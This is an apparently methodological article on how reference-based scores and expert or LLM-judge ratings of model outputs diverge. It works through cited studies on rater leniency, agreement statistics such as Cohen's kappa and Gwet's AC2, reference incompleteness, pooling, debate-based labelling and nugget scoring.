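Because no scores fell below 3, Gül and colleagues conclude that none of the answers were unsafe or misleading. This assumes that the periodontists would have noticed any unsafe answer and given it a low score, which the study did not test. Later in the paper, they acknowledge that some of the lower-scoring answers may have been misleading or incomplete. For three of the chatbots, longer answers tended to score higher for comprehensiveness. This could be because the longer answers covered more, or because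 the raters took length as a sign of coverage.

Another example, from emergency medicine, shows a clearer fault in the scale. In *Performance evaluation of large language models in the diagnosis of emergency internal medicine diseases*, Wei, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave five models the records of 154 patients and divided the same records among 15 junior doctors. Two senior emergency physicians then scored the diagnoses, including how comprehensive each list of possible diagnoses was. The median score was 4 out of 5 for the junior doctors and 5 for all five models, so the medians did not distinguish between the models.

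The models differed more than their medians show. DeepSeek-V3 received the top score in 86.4% of cases and Doubao, the lowest of the five, in 70.8%, a statistically significant difference. The junior doctors received the top score in 40.9%.

The scale, like recall, rewarded a list for including every reasonable diagnosis but did not penalise it for including unreasonable ones. In a preliminary test, Wei and colleagues limited the models to two main diagnoses and five secondary ones, and the models often listed as many as allowed. In their example, a model could list lung cancer and lupus as secondary diagnoses for a patient with an upper respiratory infection. Such a list might count as comprehensive even though it could lead to needless tests and frighten the patient. Wei and colleagues think this may have inflated the models' scores relative to the doctors'.

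The physicians agreed with each other more about accuracy than about comprehensiveness. Their intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly, was 0.899 for the main diagnosis and 0.617 for comprehensiveness. They could compare the main diagnosis with the one in the hospital record, but they had to rely more on their own judgement to decide what counted as "all reasonable diagnoses". Comprehensiveness scores were bunched at the top of the scale, which probably also lowered the correlation.

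These high scores don't prove that the raters were lenient. Patients often ask these questions about gum disease, and models have plenty of good information about them to learn from, so the best chatbots may deserve their 4.9. But careless raters can give mediocre answers the same average that careful raters give excellent ones, so we can't tell from the scores alone which happened.

### When nearly every rating is high, agreement is hard to measure

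Researchers often report how well raters agreed as evidence that their ratings are reliable. But two raters who give almost everything a 5 will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, the most common correction for this, is:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often the raters would agree if each kept the same mix of scores but assigned them at random. Suppose two raters each give 90 of 100 answers the top mark and 10 a lower mark. The expected agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. If they agree on 84 answers, kappa is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.11, which looks very poor. If they each gave the top mark to half of the answers, the expected agreement would be 50%, and the same 84% would give a kappa of 0.68.

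Kappa also becomes unstable because it depends on a handful of answers. In the first case, both raters give lower marks to the same 2 answers. If they agreed on 5 instead, with each still giving 10 lower marks, kappa would rise from 0.11 to 0.44.

In the gum disease study, the two periodontists gave the same comprehensiveness score to 70.2% of answers and were within one point of each other on 95.7%, but their weighted kappa, which treats large disagreements as worse than small ones, was only 0.169. The low kappa means that their scores contain little evidence that they could tell which answers were better, even though they rarely disagreed by much.

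*From Judgments to Issues*, the study of Italian tax judgments, uses another measure, Gwet's AC2, for this reason. AC2 estimates chance agreement differently and stays high when most scores are the same. The study's two legal experts scored the model's summaries and other text from 1 to 5, and most of their average scores were above 4.7. The table applies the simplest version of Gwet's measure, for two possible marks, to the invented raters above.

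| Raters' use of the top mark | Exact agreement | Cohen's kappa | Gwet's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the answers | 84% | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 90%, agreeing on 2 lower marks | 84% | 0.11 | 0.80 |
| 90%, agreeing on 5 lower marks | 90% | 0.44 | 0.88 |

Gwet's AC2 is more stable, but a high value is easy to misread. Two raters who gave every answer a 5 without reading it would get a perfect AC2. In the legal study, both experts gave the stated outcome a 5 on all 28 issues they both scored, so their AC2 was 1. Kappa is undefined here because its formula gives 0/0. The experts may well have been right, since a court's decision is usually easy to identify. But their agreement doesn't show that they would have noticed a wrong outcome, because neither gave any of these outcomes a lower score.

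### Recall measured against evidence

The legal study also shows how a model can miss many issues and still get high ratings for completeness. The experts gave the model's summaries an average of 4.85 out of 5 for completeness. They had also written their own lists of the legal issues before looking at the model's, and the model had found only 70% of the issues on one expert's lists and 82% of those on the other's. The experts rated only the summaries of issues that the model had found, so a summary could score well even if the model had missed another issue in the same judgment.

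Part of the shortfall was deliberate, because the prompt asked for the main issues, "typically one or two". The experts found an average of about two issues per judgment, and more in some.

For long factual answers, researchers can instead build a list of facts from documents. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) did this in *Beyond Precision* for biographies and two other sets of prompts. They used a language model to extract separate facts from web pages or Wikipedia articles about each prompt. Another model then checked what share of these facts an answer covered (its recall) and what share of the answer's own claims the documents supported (its precision). The table shows the range across six models, most of them small and all from 2024 or 2025.

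| Prompts | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 6–14% | 3–11% |
| LongForm, based on web pages and how-to guides | 20–33% | 4–9% |
| LongFact, covering 38 topics | 29–39% | 30–44% |

Jafari and colleagues conclude that models are substantially better at precision than at recall. This is true for the first two sets of prompts, but on LongFact, three of the six models had higher recall than precision. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, for example, had a recall of 44.4% and a precision of 28.6%. It also wrote the most, with about eight claims for every fact on the list, which gave it more chances to cover each fact but also to state something the documents did not support.

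The precision figures are probably much too low. Most of the unsupported claims did not contradict the retrieved pages, and many may have been true but missing from them. Missing evidence lowers precision more than it lowers recall, so the models' true precision could exceed their recall on LongFact too.

Recall may also be too low here because the model was instructed to extract facts that offered new insights or "something unusual about the topic" and to avoid general statements. A biography that covers a person's main achievements could still miss many of these unusual details.

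When Jafari and colleagues ranked the facts by importance, models covered the few most important ones more reliably than the full set. A specialist who judges completeness by the main points could then reasonably give a high score to an answer with low recall. If specialists do this, part of the gap between the two scores comes from different standards of completeness rather than from leniency. The study did not include human ratings, so it can't show how large that part is.

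### When people are stricter than automated judges

People are sometimes harsher than an automated judge, so evaluators can't correct for leniency simply by lowering every rating. People were harsher when they marked the planted flaws in Xu and colleagues' study. In the code review study, they gave all five older tools lower scores than GPT-4 did for completeness, identifying problems, explaining them clearly, suggesting practical fixes, being specific and pointing to the right place in the code. People gave one tool, CodeReviewer, 1.0 out of 10 for the clarity of its explanations, while GPT-4 gave it 3.4.

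The same people were more generous than GPT-4 about how readable and brief the comments were. A comment such as "Why is this needed" is short and easy to read, but it doesn't help anyone fix the code. The people seem to have used the whole scale, giving high marks for style and very low ones for substance, while GPT-4 stayed closer to the middle. A single number for how lenient people are would be misleading because it would average differences in opposite directions.

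*A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues, 2024) compared how trained human assessors and an automated tool called UMBRELA judged the relevance of passages to search queries. The human assessors applied the criteria more strictly. Although the study measured relevance rather than accuracy, its result is a reason not to assume that human raters will be more lenient than an automated tool.

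Even the gum disease study has a few scores that look too low. When asked whether gum disease can get better without treatment, GPT-5.5 and Monica AI gave answers that agreed in substance with a reference answer one of the researchers had written beforehand, but the periodontists gave each an average score of 3.5 or lower. Gül and colleagues attribute some of these low scores to differences between the raters. The periodontists may also have wanted something the reference answer lacked.

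Evaluators therefore have to measure how often raters accept invalid answers and reject valid ones, for each panel and task. A panel that accepts 40% of invalid answers and rejects 10% of valid ones will overrate a model whose answers are 50% valid, scoring it at 65%, and underrate one whose answers are 95% valid, scoring it at 87.5%.

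## Experiments that changed what evaluators were shown or asked

Expert ratings and reference-based scores often measure different things. Researchers can test how much this contributes to the disagreement between them by keeping the outputs the same and changing what evaluators see or judge.

### The same summaries under four sets of instructions

In *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers use four methods to judge 12 systems' summaries of 100 news articles. The systems are long out of date, but the experiment is mainly about the people judging them.

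| Method | What the workers saw | What they judged |
|---|---|---|
| Summary alone | No article and no reference | How good it seemed as a summary of some longer article |
| With the article | The article | How well it captured all the key points and only those |
| With a reference | A reference summary, but no article | How similar the information in the two summaries was |
| Fact by fact | A reference summary and a list of its facts | Whether the summary contained each fact |

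The first three methods used a scale from 1 to 5. The fact-by-fact score was the share of facts found, with a penalty for summaries longer than the reference.

Workers scored the systems much the same whether they saw the summary with the article or the summary alone, with a correlation of 0.93 between the systems' average scores. But the scores given with the article had a correlation of −0.25 with the scores given with a reference, and −0.09 with the fact-by-fact scores. With only 12 systems, neither is clearly different from zero. The two methods that used a reference agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.76.

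Length explains much of this. Longer summaries got higher scores from workers who had the article (a correlation of 0.88) and lower scores from workers who compared them with a reference (−0.55). All 12 systems wrote longer summaries than the references on average, so the extra length often added material that the reference lacked. The standard formula for a partial correlation estimates what would remain if all the systems wrote summaries of the same length:

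(−0.247 + 0.875 × 0.550) / √((1 − 0.875²) × (1 − 0.550²)) = 0.58

This rough estimate suggests that the two methods had something in common. They disagreed largely because one rewarded extra material and the other penalised it.

The correlation of 0.93 is more worrying for ratings, because someone who hasn't seen the article can't know whether a summary covers its key points. Workers may be able to recognize good summaries without the article, or they may apply the same general tastes whether or not they have it. Liu and colleagues looked at four workers who had each judged about 20 articles. These workers' scores with the article correlated at 0.40 with their own scores for the summary alone, but at only 0.19 with other workers' scores with the article. This points towards personal taste, although four workers is a very small sample.

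In a second comparison, GPT-3 scored highest of four systems when workers saw the article, at 3.76 out of 5, and lowest when they saw a reference, at 2.74. BART scored 3.52 and 2.93. GPT-3's summaries were not longer on average than BART's, so length does not explain its lead. Workers also liked GPT-3's summaries best when they did not see the article. Workers who saw the article rated the reference summaries 2.94, lower than the summaries from any of the systems. A system that copied the references word for word would therefore have had a perfect reference-based score but the lowest rating from these workers.

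The experiment can't separate the effect of the material from the effect of the question. When the researchers replaced the article with a reference, they also stopped asking about key points and started asking about similarity.

### Asking experts about recall instead of preference

Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, come closer to isolating the question, because the same experts answered different questions about the same reports. "Deep research" systems search the literature and write long reports with citations. The study used ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark in which Gemini 2.5 Flash scores such reports on computer science questions. It gives four scores:

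- answer recall, the share of the points on a rubric that the report covers
- answer relevance, the share of paragraphs that address the question
- citation recall, the share of claims that their citations fully support
- citation precision, the share of citations that support the claim they are attached to

The researchers recruited five experts, four with doctorates and one with a master's degree. Four specialised in computer science and one in mathematics. In the first setting, experts read three reports on each question they were randomly assigned and ranked them by personal preference, with ties allowed. The rankings covered 600 pairs of reports over 200 questions, and two experts judged each pair.

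The experts agreed on 55.0% of the pairs. This is further above chance than it would be with two verdicts, because they could also call a tie. The figure counts a tie against a preference as disagreement. Hwang and colleagues report that half credit for such cases would raise agreement to 82.9%, but that can't be right, because half credit could raise it to at most 77.5%. If 82.9% is the figure for full credit, the experts had opposite preferences on only about 17% of pairs.

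The average of Gemini's four scores agreed with the experts' preferences on 51.6% of pairs, almost as often as the experts agreed with one another. Answer recall alone agreed on 47.3%. Using a different judge made little difference. When the researchers reran the benchmark with six models as judges, agreement for answer recall ranged from 44.6% to 48.7%.

Changing the question made a much bigger difference. In the second, "near-expert" setting, the four computer scientists each chose five questions close to their own field. They rated how fully each report covered what they expected, marked irrelevant paragraphs and checked some of the claims against their citations. They then ranked the reports by overall preference, as before. In the third, "deep-expert" setting, all five experts did the same for five questions they had written themselves, on topics they knew intimately.

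The table shows how often Gemini's scores agreed with the experts, first when the experts gave an overall preference and then when they judged the same quality that Gemini scored. Rank correlations are in brackets.

| Gemini's score | Near-experts, preference | Near-experts, same quality | Deep experts, preference | Deep experts, same quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer recall | 25.0% (0.00) | 58.3% (0.49) | 25.3% (0.09) | 60.0% (0.21) |
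| Answer relevance | 31.7% (0.00) | 43.3% (0.26) | 22.7% (−0.02) | 54.7% (0.23) |
| Citation recall | 43.3% (0.31) | 63.3% (0.59) | 49.3% (0.29) | 53.3% (0.43) |
| Citation precision | 53.3% (0.38) | 50.0% (0.32) | 49.3% (0.22) | 50.7% (0.27) |

The near-experts' preferences among the reports had no relation to the automated recall score, but when the same people judged the recall of the same reports, their judgments matched the score reasonably well. The lack of a relation therefore doesn't show that the score was worthless, because the near-experts had been ranking the reports on something other than recall.

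The samples are small, with 60 pairs from 20 questions for the near-experts and 75 pairs from 25 questions for the deep experts. Even so, the rise in the near-experts' agreement from 25.0% to 58.3% is too large to plausibly be due to chance. The deep experts' result is harder to interpret, because their agreement rose by about as much but the rank correlation rose only from 0.09 to 0.21.

Ties may be part of the reason. The researchers set how close two of Gemini's scores had to be to count as a tie, so that Gemini had about as many ties as the experts. If experts often give two reports the same mark for recall, Gemini will also have more ties, and the two will agree more often by chance. For example, if Gemini and the experts each called 20% of pairs a tie and split the rest evenly, they would agree on 36% of pairs by chance. With 70% ties, they would agree on about 54%. The rank correlations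 are therefore more reliable here, and they improve clearly for near-experts but only slightly for deep experts.

Hwang and colleagues conclude that the automated judge resembles a near-expert more than a deep expert. This is plausible, because deep experts may expect points that the rubric lacks. But the two settings also used different questions, one of the six systems changed, and the samples were so small that the difference between correlations of 0.49 and 0.21 could be due to chance.

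Citation precision hardly changed, probably because the experts chose which claims to check, so they and Gemini often checked different ones. In a follow-up, 15 researchers answered the same questions as Gemini about the same 80 claims. Their verdicts matched Gemini's in 69% of cases when the question was whether a claim had full support, and in 75% when it was whether a particular citation backed up its claim. These figures are for single claims rather than pairs of reports, so they aren't comparable with the table. The researchers applied a stricter standard, since in 85% of the disagreements about full support, Gemini accepted the claim and the researcher did not.

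### What a reference does to a model judge

The other experiments mostly changed the inputs to language models acting as judges. People might react differently, but a model can judge the same text many times with only one input changed.

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, compared judges that saw the source passages for an answer with judges that did not. In one of their examples, someone asked what it usually costs to add a storey to a house, and a system replied that it could not tell from the passages it had retrieved. The judge read this answer three times without the passages and found nothing wrong. When it had the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a range of prices per square foot.

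A more expensive judge model did not make up for a missing source document. On 1,100 claims that people had already checked, three models from Google and Anthropic had balanced accuracies of 0.565 to 0.587 without the document and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty claims that the judge flags and the share of sound claims that it does not flag, so guessing gives 0.5.

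Many evaluators already have a reference answer and might give the judge that answer instead of the source, or give it both. Kumar and colleagues tested this on news summaries whose sentences people had labelled as faulty or sound. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash look for errors in the summaries using four different sets of material. In this table, "precision" is the share of the judge's reported errors that were real, not the share of a model's answers that match a reference.

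| What the judge saw besides the summary | Faulty sentences flagged | Sound sentences flagged | Precision of complaints | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 80% | 0.544 | 0.565 |
| A reference summary | about 95% | 85% | 0.535 | 0.552 |
| The article | 84% | 31% | 0.739 | 0.769 |
| The article and a reference summary | 93% | 70% | 0.579 | 0.618 |

Showing the judge the article raised its precision by 0.195, and adding a reference summary lowered it by 0.160, or 82% of the gain. With the reference, the judge flagged more than twice as many error-free sentences but didn't miss more errors.

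The reference summaries were correct, but each was only one of many acceptable summaries. Suppose an article contains 20 facts worth reporting, and the reference and the model's summary each contain 5 of them, with 2 in common. A judge that relies on the reference will flag the model's other 3 facts as unsupported, even though they are true. Reference incompleteness therefore affects judges who check for errors as well as scores that count matches.

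It is less obvious why the judge still made this mistake when it had the article, which supported the sound sentences. Kumar and colleagues suggest that comparing two short summaries is easier than finding the relevant passage in an article, but they did not test this. They ran the conditions that included a reference three times and got similar results, but they used only one judge and one set of summaries.

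On questions with a single correct answer, a reference answer made the judge more accurate. Its balanced accuracy was 0.645 when it was given only the question and the answer to be judged, 0.852 when it was also given a passage containing the relevant facts, and 0.919 when it was given the reference answer instead of the passage. Part of the reference's advantage over the passage is trivial, because a correct answer will repeat the reference. But the judge also identified slightly more of the wrong answers with the reference (88.2%) than with the passage (85.0%).

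The starting point of 0.645 was also unusually low, apparently because seeing the question misled the judge. Without the question, the judge's balanced accuracy was 0.145 higher, and it wrongly flagged 20% of correct answers instead of 54%. Kumar and colleagues think the question prompted the judge to produce its own answer and use it as a reference. The wording of the instructions also differed, so this explanation remains a guess.

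*References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* complicates the advice to keep references away from open-ended tasks. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 11 models choose the better of two responses to open-ended requests, and measured how often they made the same choice as people. The models agreed with people 73.7% of the time without a reference, and 79.1% of the time with a reference written by GPT-4o, a stronger model, and explicit instructions on how to use it. Two older prompts that supplied the reference with little guidance reached only 74.0% and 74.8%, about two points more than the same prompts without it. The reference and explicit instructions also raised agreement on a set of summaries, from 71.0% to 74.5%.

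These results are compatible with the news experiment because the judges had different tasks. A judge that checks each sentence will wrongly mark a true statement as an error whenever the reference omits that fact. When a judge instead chooses between two responses, it may mark both down for going beyond the reference, and the two mistakes partly cancel out. A reference can therefore be useful for ranking responses even if it is unreliable for counting their errors.

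The instructions also matter. Shi and colleagues told the judges to discourage content that went beyond the reference. This rule may suit requests for a brief response, but it would be a bad one for judging a list of a paper's weaknesses, where points missing from the reference are often valid.

*HoWToBench* (2026), a benchmark of writing ability, shows that the effect of a reference can vary with the prompt and the evaluator model. With a simple prompt, Gemini's scores for the writing systems had a correlation with human scores of 0.16 with a reference and 0.70 without. With a rubric, the correlation was 0.72 with a reference and 0.42 without. A reference raised DeepSeek's correlation under both prompts. The correlations come from only a few systems, so the exact values are unreliable, but an evaluator clearly can't assume that a reference will help.

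### When the judge disagrees with the reference

In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges would follow a reference they believed was wrong. They replaced the reference answers to factual questions with incorrect ones and had 13 models grade answers against them. One question asked for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. The researchers changed the reference from "Shere Khan" to "Bing Russell" and submitted "Bing Russell" as the answer. A judge marked the answer incorrect, although it should have been marked correct because it matched the reference.

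Some of the wrong references came at random from other questions, while others were plausible mistakes. The table shows how many percentage points the judges' accuracy fell on SciQ, a set of science questions. Accuracy here means how often a judge followed the reference it was given.

| Judge | Random wrong reference | Plausible wrong reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 59.8 | 13.2 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 49.3 | 19.1 |
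| GPT-4o | 48.7 | 22.0 |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 13.8 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5 | 2.3 | 1.3 |

The judges failed in different ways. With random wrong references, GPT-4o accepted only 14.0% of the answers that matched the reference, but it also rejected 85.5% of the true answers, which did not match. It generally accepted an answer only if it was true and also matched the reference. Llama-3.3-70B accepted about 58% of the true answers even though they contradicted the reference, so it often did not follow the reference.

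Judge models had almost no trouble when the wrong reference matched their own answer. This suggests that the problem is conflict between the reference and the model's own answer, rather than the difficulty of the task. Telling GPT-4o to rely only on the reference reduced its drop from 48.7 to 34.1 points. Asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 66.2 points, though it helped slightly with plausible errors.

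Lee and colleagues conclude that more capable models do not solve the problem. This is true of larger models within some families, but GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 points on any of the four datasets, and the reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B did far better than the ordinary one. The plausible errors are also a better guide to real references, whose errors are seldom as implausible as naming a random person as Mowgli's enemy.

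A judge that overrides its reference produces something between an expert rating and a reference-based score. This can help when the reference is wrong. In the audit by Kamalloo and colleagues, a reference wrongly gave "K'iche" as Mexico's largest ethnic group, and a judge with the correct information could have accepted "Mestizos". But a judge with outdated information would reject answers that match an updated reference. Recall then depends on the judge's information as well as on how much of the reference a model's output covers, so two evaluators with the same reference can get different scores because their judges use different information. A judge that always follows the reference avoids this but repeats every mistake in it.

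### Differences between experts that remain

Experts can still disagree when everyone is asked the same question. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), experts and GPT-5.5 used the same criteria to compare research reports produced by AI systems. Five experts judged each of 10 pairs. Two experts who judged the same pair agreed 58% of the time, while GPT-5.5 agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time.

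Consistency alone could explain this result, so GPT-5.5 was not necessarily the better judge. If each expert independently gives the more common verdict 70% of the time, two experts will agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of pairs, while a judge that always gives the more common verdict will agree with each expert on 70%. With only 10 pairs, the true value behind the 68% could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%.

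Agreement also depends on how different the outputs are. Hwang and colleagues found that their experts agreed on 73.1% of pairs when one report came from the best system and the other from the worst, but on only 55.3% when the reports came from the two best systems. The automated score's agreement with the experts fell even more, from 83.7% to 43.4%. So a study that compares a strong system with a weak one can make its evaluation method look much more reliable than it would be for choosing between good systems.

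Some of the disagreement arises because experts value different qualities. Hwang and colleagues compared each expert's preferences with the same expert's ratings of separate qualities. One expert's preferences mostly followed recall and relevance, while another's followed relevance and how well the citations supported the claims. Suppose report A covers 80% of the expected points and supports 60% of its claims, while report B covers 60% and supports 80%. Two experts could agree on these figures and still prefer different reports. An expert who gives recall twice the weight of support would score A at 73% and B at 67%, and an expert with the opposite weights would reverse the scores.

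Asking about recall and citations separately would remove that disagreement, but not any disagreement about which points a report should cover. Experts don't always hold such views firmly, though. Hwang and colleagues showed experts 151 cases in which the experts and Gemini had disagreed about whether a passage was relevant. The experts insisted on their own verdict in only about one in six, and otherwise accepted Gemini's verdict or called the difference subjective. They often saw Gemini's reasons, which may have persuaded some of them. They accepted its verdict more often on questions they had chosen than on questions they had written themselves.

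A shared reference can settle what an answer should contain. In the study of fire-safety questions by Chae and colleagues, the two researchers who judged answers against the agency's official replies agreed very closely (kappa = 0.88). The reference was probably not the only reason, because those questions were narrower than a request for a research report. Raters who agree because they rely on the same reference can also miss what it omits, unless they have other evidence to check it against.

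## Evaluation designs that bring the two scores together

In the invented example, 80% of a model's 50 answers are valid, but raters accept 88% and only 32% match the reference. Evaluators can narrow such a gap between the two scores by checking the unmatched answers, building a better reference, or measuring how lenient the raters are. Each design corrects one or two causes of the gap, and some add a new error.

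### Adjudicating the unmatched answers

The most direct design is adjudication, in which experts check the unmatched answers against the evidence. In the example, they accept 24 of the 34 unmatched answers. The reference lacks 20 of these and has the other 4 at a different level of detail. Precision rises from 32% to its true value, (16 + 24) / 50 = 80%.

Experts can check a random sample of the unmatched answers instead of all of them. If a model had given thousands of answers in the same proportions, experts would accept about 71 of 100 sampled answers. The corrected precision would again be 80%, give or take about 6 points.

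Adjudication corrects for missing references and for level of detail, but not for leniency. Experts who accept 40% of wrong answers would accept 28 of the 34, which would make the corrected precision (16 + 28) / 50 = 88%. The raters' acceptance rate is also 88%, so the two scores would agree, but both would be 8 points too high.

An adjudicator does not always side with the human label. In *Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) had human assessors and GPT-4o judge whether the passages that systems cited supported the systems' sentences. TREC is a series of evaluations organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system retrieves documents and uses them to write an answer. An independent judge then reviewed 537 sentence-passage pairs on which NIST's assessors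 and GPT-4o had disagreed. Where the assessors had worked unaided, the independent judge agreed with them on 31% of the disputed pairs, with GPT-4o on 51%, and with neither on the remaining 18%. In some cases an assessor had overlooked a statement in the middle or at the end of a passage. A single adjudicator can't settle who was right, so disputed items need at least two who work separately.

Adjudicators should also judge before they see a model's verdict. NIST's assessors agreed with GPT-4o's labels on 72% of pairs when they saw the labels first, and on 56% when they worked unaided. The two conditions covered different topics, so seeing the labels may not explain the whole difference.

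### Keeping new finds out of recall

Adding the 20 newly found answers to the reference corrects precision but inflates recall to 57%, because all the new entries come from the model's own output. If the evaluators leave the reference unchanged and only fix the 4 failed matches, recall is 20/50, the correct 40%.

*Evaluating Generative Language Models in Information Extraction as Subjective Question Correction* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a score that has this problem. One language model matches a system's answers to the reference, and a second checks whether the source text implies each unmatched answer. Answers that pass count as correct in both precision and recall, with a weight that depends on the second model's confidence. Fan and colleagues checked 200 of these answers by hand and found that 80% were correct, so the precision figure is reasonable, if a little generous.

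The recall figure is harder to defend. Its formula adds the system's own finds to the matches and divides by the size of the reference. If each find counted fully, recall in the invented example would be (20 + 20) / 50 = 80% with the original reference, or 57% with the enlarged one. On a task of extracting relations from news text, general-purpose models scored 34.5 to 38.2 points higher by this method than by ordinary F1, while a specialised system gained only 2.7 points. Better matching must explain some of that difference, but the rest may arise because the method rewards models that output a lot outside the reference.

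Evaluators can avoid the problem by using the enlarged list to measure precision and the original list, with its matching errors corrected, to measure recall.

### Pooling answers from many systems

Pooling reduces the advantage that any one system gets from an enlarged reference. Evaluators merge the answers of many systems, remove duplicates, and have people judge the pool without knowing which system gave which answer. Every answer they accept goes into the reference, and anything outside the pool counts as wrong. Search-engine researchers have worked this way for decades. Pooling corrects for valid answers missing from the reference, and it requires less judging per system than separate audits because several systems often give the same answer.

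Suppose a second model also gives 50 answers, 40 of them valid, and its choices are independent of the first model's. The two models would share 16 valid answers, so the pool would contain 64 of the 100 valid answers. If a third, equally good model is tested after the judging has ended, about 26 of its 40 valid answers would be in the pool.

| | True value | First model, in the pool | Third model, outside the pool |
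|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 80% | 80% | 51% |
| Recall | 40% | 63% | 40% |

The newcomer looks much worse on both measures. Its measured precision is too low because the judges never saw many of its answers. Its measured recall is correct because the pool is an independent sample for this model. The first model's measured recall is too high. With five independent models, the pool would contain about 92 valid answers, and the errors would shrink to 6 points for the newcomer's precision and 3 points for the first model's recall. Real systems miss many of the same answers, so real pools fill more slowly.

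Justin Zobel examined this problem in TREC's pools in 1998. He concluded that comparisons between systems appeared reliable but recall was overestimated, because the pools had probably missed many relevant documents. A common test for the bias is to remove the answers that only one system contributed and rescore that system as if it were new. In the example, the first model would lose 24 valid answers and its precision would fall from 80% to 32%. Such a large drop clearly suggests that two systems are too few.

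Old pools can be unfair to new kinds of systems. In *Completing Missing Annotation*, Ban, Choi and colleagues (2026) ran 25 search systems on seven existing test collections and looked for relevant passages that had no label. On average, these made up 17.1% of a system's top ten results, ranging from 6.5% for one older system to 22.3% for one that uses a language model to rewrite queries. Filling in the missing labels changed the rank of 20 of the 25 systems.

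### Filling gaps through a debate between models

Judging a large pool by hand is expensive, so Ban and colleagues developed DREAM, which leaves only the hard cases to people. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B receive a question, its known answers and a passage. One copy starts from the position that the passage is relevant, the other from the position that it isn't. Each criticises the other's argument, quotes evidence from the passage and gives a verdict. If they agree within two rounds, their verdict becomes the label. Otherwise, three crowdworkers read the arguments and vote.

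Ban and colleagues tested the method on 700 passages that experts had labelled, and compared it with a single copy of the same model.

| | Relevant passages accepted | Irrelevant passages accepted | Sent to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 97.5% | 49.8% | 0% |
| DREAM | 98.4% | 8.1% | 3.5% |

The single model was lenient, and the debate removed most of that leniency. At the same rates, the single model would accept about 28 of the 34 unmatched answers in the invented example, for a corrected precision of 89%, while DREAM would accept about 24, for 81%.

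The copies disagreed on 4,056 of the 116,622 passages in the full pool, and having people label those cost about $506. The method found 29,824 relevant passages that the original collections had missed, more than four times the 6,976 they already had.

Those additions still contain errors, because nobody reviews a verdict when both copies agree. Most of the pool is irrelevant, so even a low error rate produces many false additions. If DREAM accepts 8.1% of irrelevant passages across the whole pool, about a quarter of the 29,824 additions are wrong. More rounds of debate did not reliably reduce the number of wrong agreements, and two copies of one model probably share many mistakes. Checking a random sample of the agreed verdicts would show how common these errors are.

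The task also suits debate because the models have the answers and need only decide whether a passage supports one of them. Deciding whether a criticism of a paper is fair would be harder.

When the crowdworkers could read the arguments, their accuracy on the disputed passages rose from 87.3% to 92.0%. This is safer than showing people a single model's label, because they see a case for each side.

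### Estimating how many answers nobody has listed

Even a large pool leaves out the answers that no system gave. Capture-recapture, which biologists use to count wild animals, estimates the total number of answers by multiplying the lengths of two independent lists and dividing by the number of answers that appear on both.

In the invented example, 20 of the model's 40 valid answers are among the 50 reference entries, so the estimated total number of valid answers is 50 × 40 / 20 = 100. The two lists together contain 70 different answers, so about 30 are in neither.

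The estimate takes very little extra work once experts have adjudicated the answers and repaired the matches. Without the repair, the lists would appear to share only 16 answers, and the estimate would be 125. The estimate is also sensitive to chance. An overlap of 15 would give 133 answers, and an overlap of 25 would give 80.

A more serious problem is that the estimate falls to 67 when both lists favour obvious answers. Estimating obvious and obscure answers separately doesn't solve this if the reference contains only the 50 obvious ones. The model's 30 obvious answers give the correct estimate, 50 × 30 / 30 = 50, but its 10 obscure answers give 0 × 10 / 0, which is undefined.

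Capture-recapture doesn't give an independent estimate of recall either, because dividing the model's 40 valid answers by the estimated total always gives the recall against the original reference, here 40%. The method is useful for judging how incomplete a reference is, and an estimated total far above the number of entries in the reference is a good reason to find more people to write entries.

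### Scoring by short required facts

For long answers, evaluators can write a list of short facts that a good answer should contain. TREC calls these "nuggets". Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Nugget Recall*, describe how the 2024 RAG track used them. Assessors read the relevant documents for a question, wrote up to 20 facts, and marked each as "vital" or merely "okay". They then checked which facts each system's answer contained. For a question about the part African rulers played in the triangular trade, one vital fact was that they sold slaves to European traders. The main score is:

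strict vital recall = vital facts fully present in the answer / all vital facts

This design mostly corrects for level of detail, because the facts are all about the same length (seven or eight words) and assessors compare meanings rather than wording. The reference is also more complete than a single model answer would be, since the facts come from many documents. But the design measures only recall, so false statements don't lower the score.

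Writing the facts took an assessor about 2.5 hours per question, or about an hour if GPT-4o supplied a draft to edit. Pradeep and colleagues also had GPT-4o both write the facts and check the answers. Its ranking of the 45 sets of answers was close to the assessors' ranking (a rank correlation of 0.887), but the average correlation within single questions was only 0.490. That average rose to 0.662 when people edited the facts and GPT-4o only checked the answers. The fully automatic version is therefore good enough for comparing systems over many questions, but unreliable for finding out what is wrong with a particular answer.

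Models are much worse at writing the facts for an answer key without documents or a reference answer. Bartles, Gupta and Demner-Fushman (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Accurately Generate Answer Keys for Health-related Questions?*, compared lists written by 17 models with 498 facts that experts had taken from 40 reference answers. The best list had an F1 of 76% when the model could see the reference answer and 35% when it saw only the question. The 35% is low partly because the reference answers are incomplete. If the reference answer recommends surgery without naming a procedure, a model that names specific operations gets no credit for them. Bartles and colleagues expect this not to affect the ranking, because every model is scored against the same list. That seems too optimistic, since models that give more detail would lose more points.

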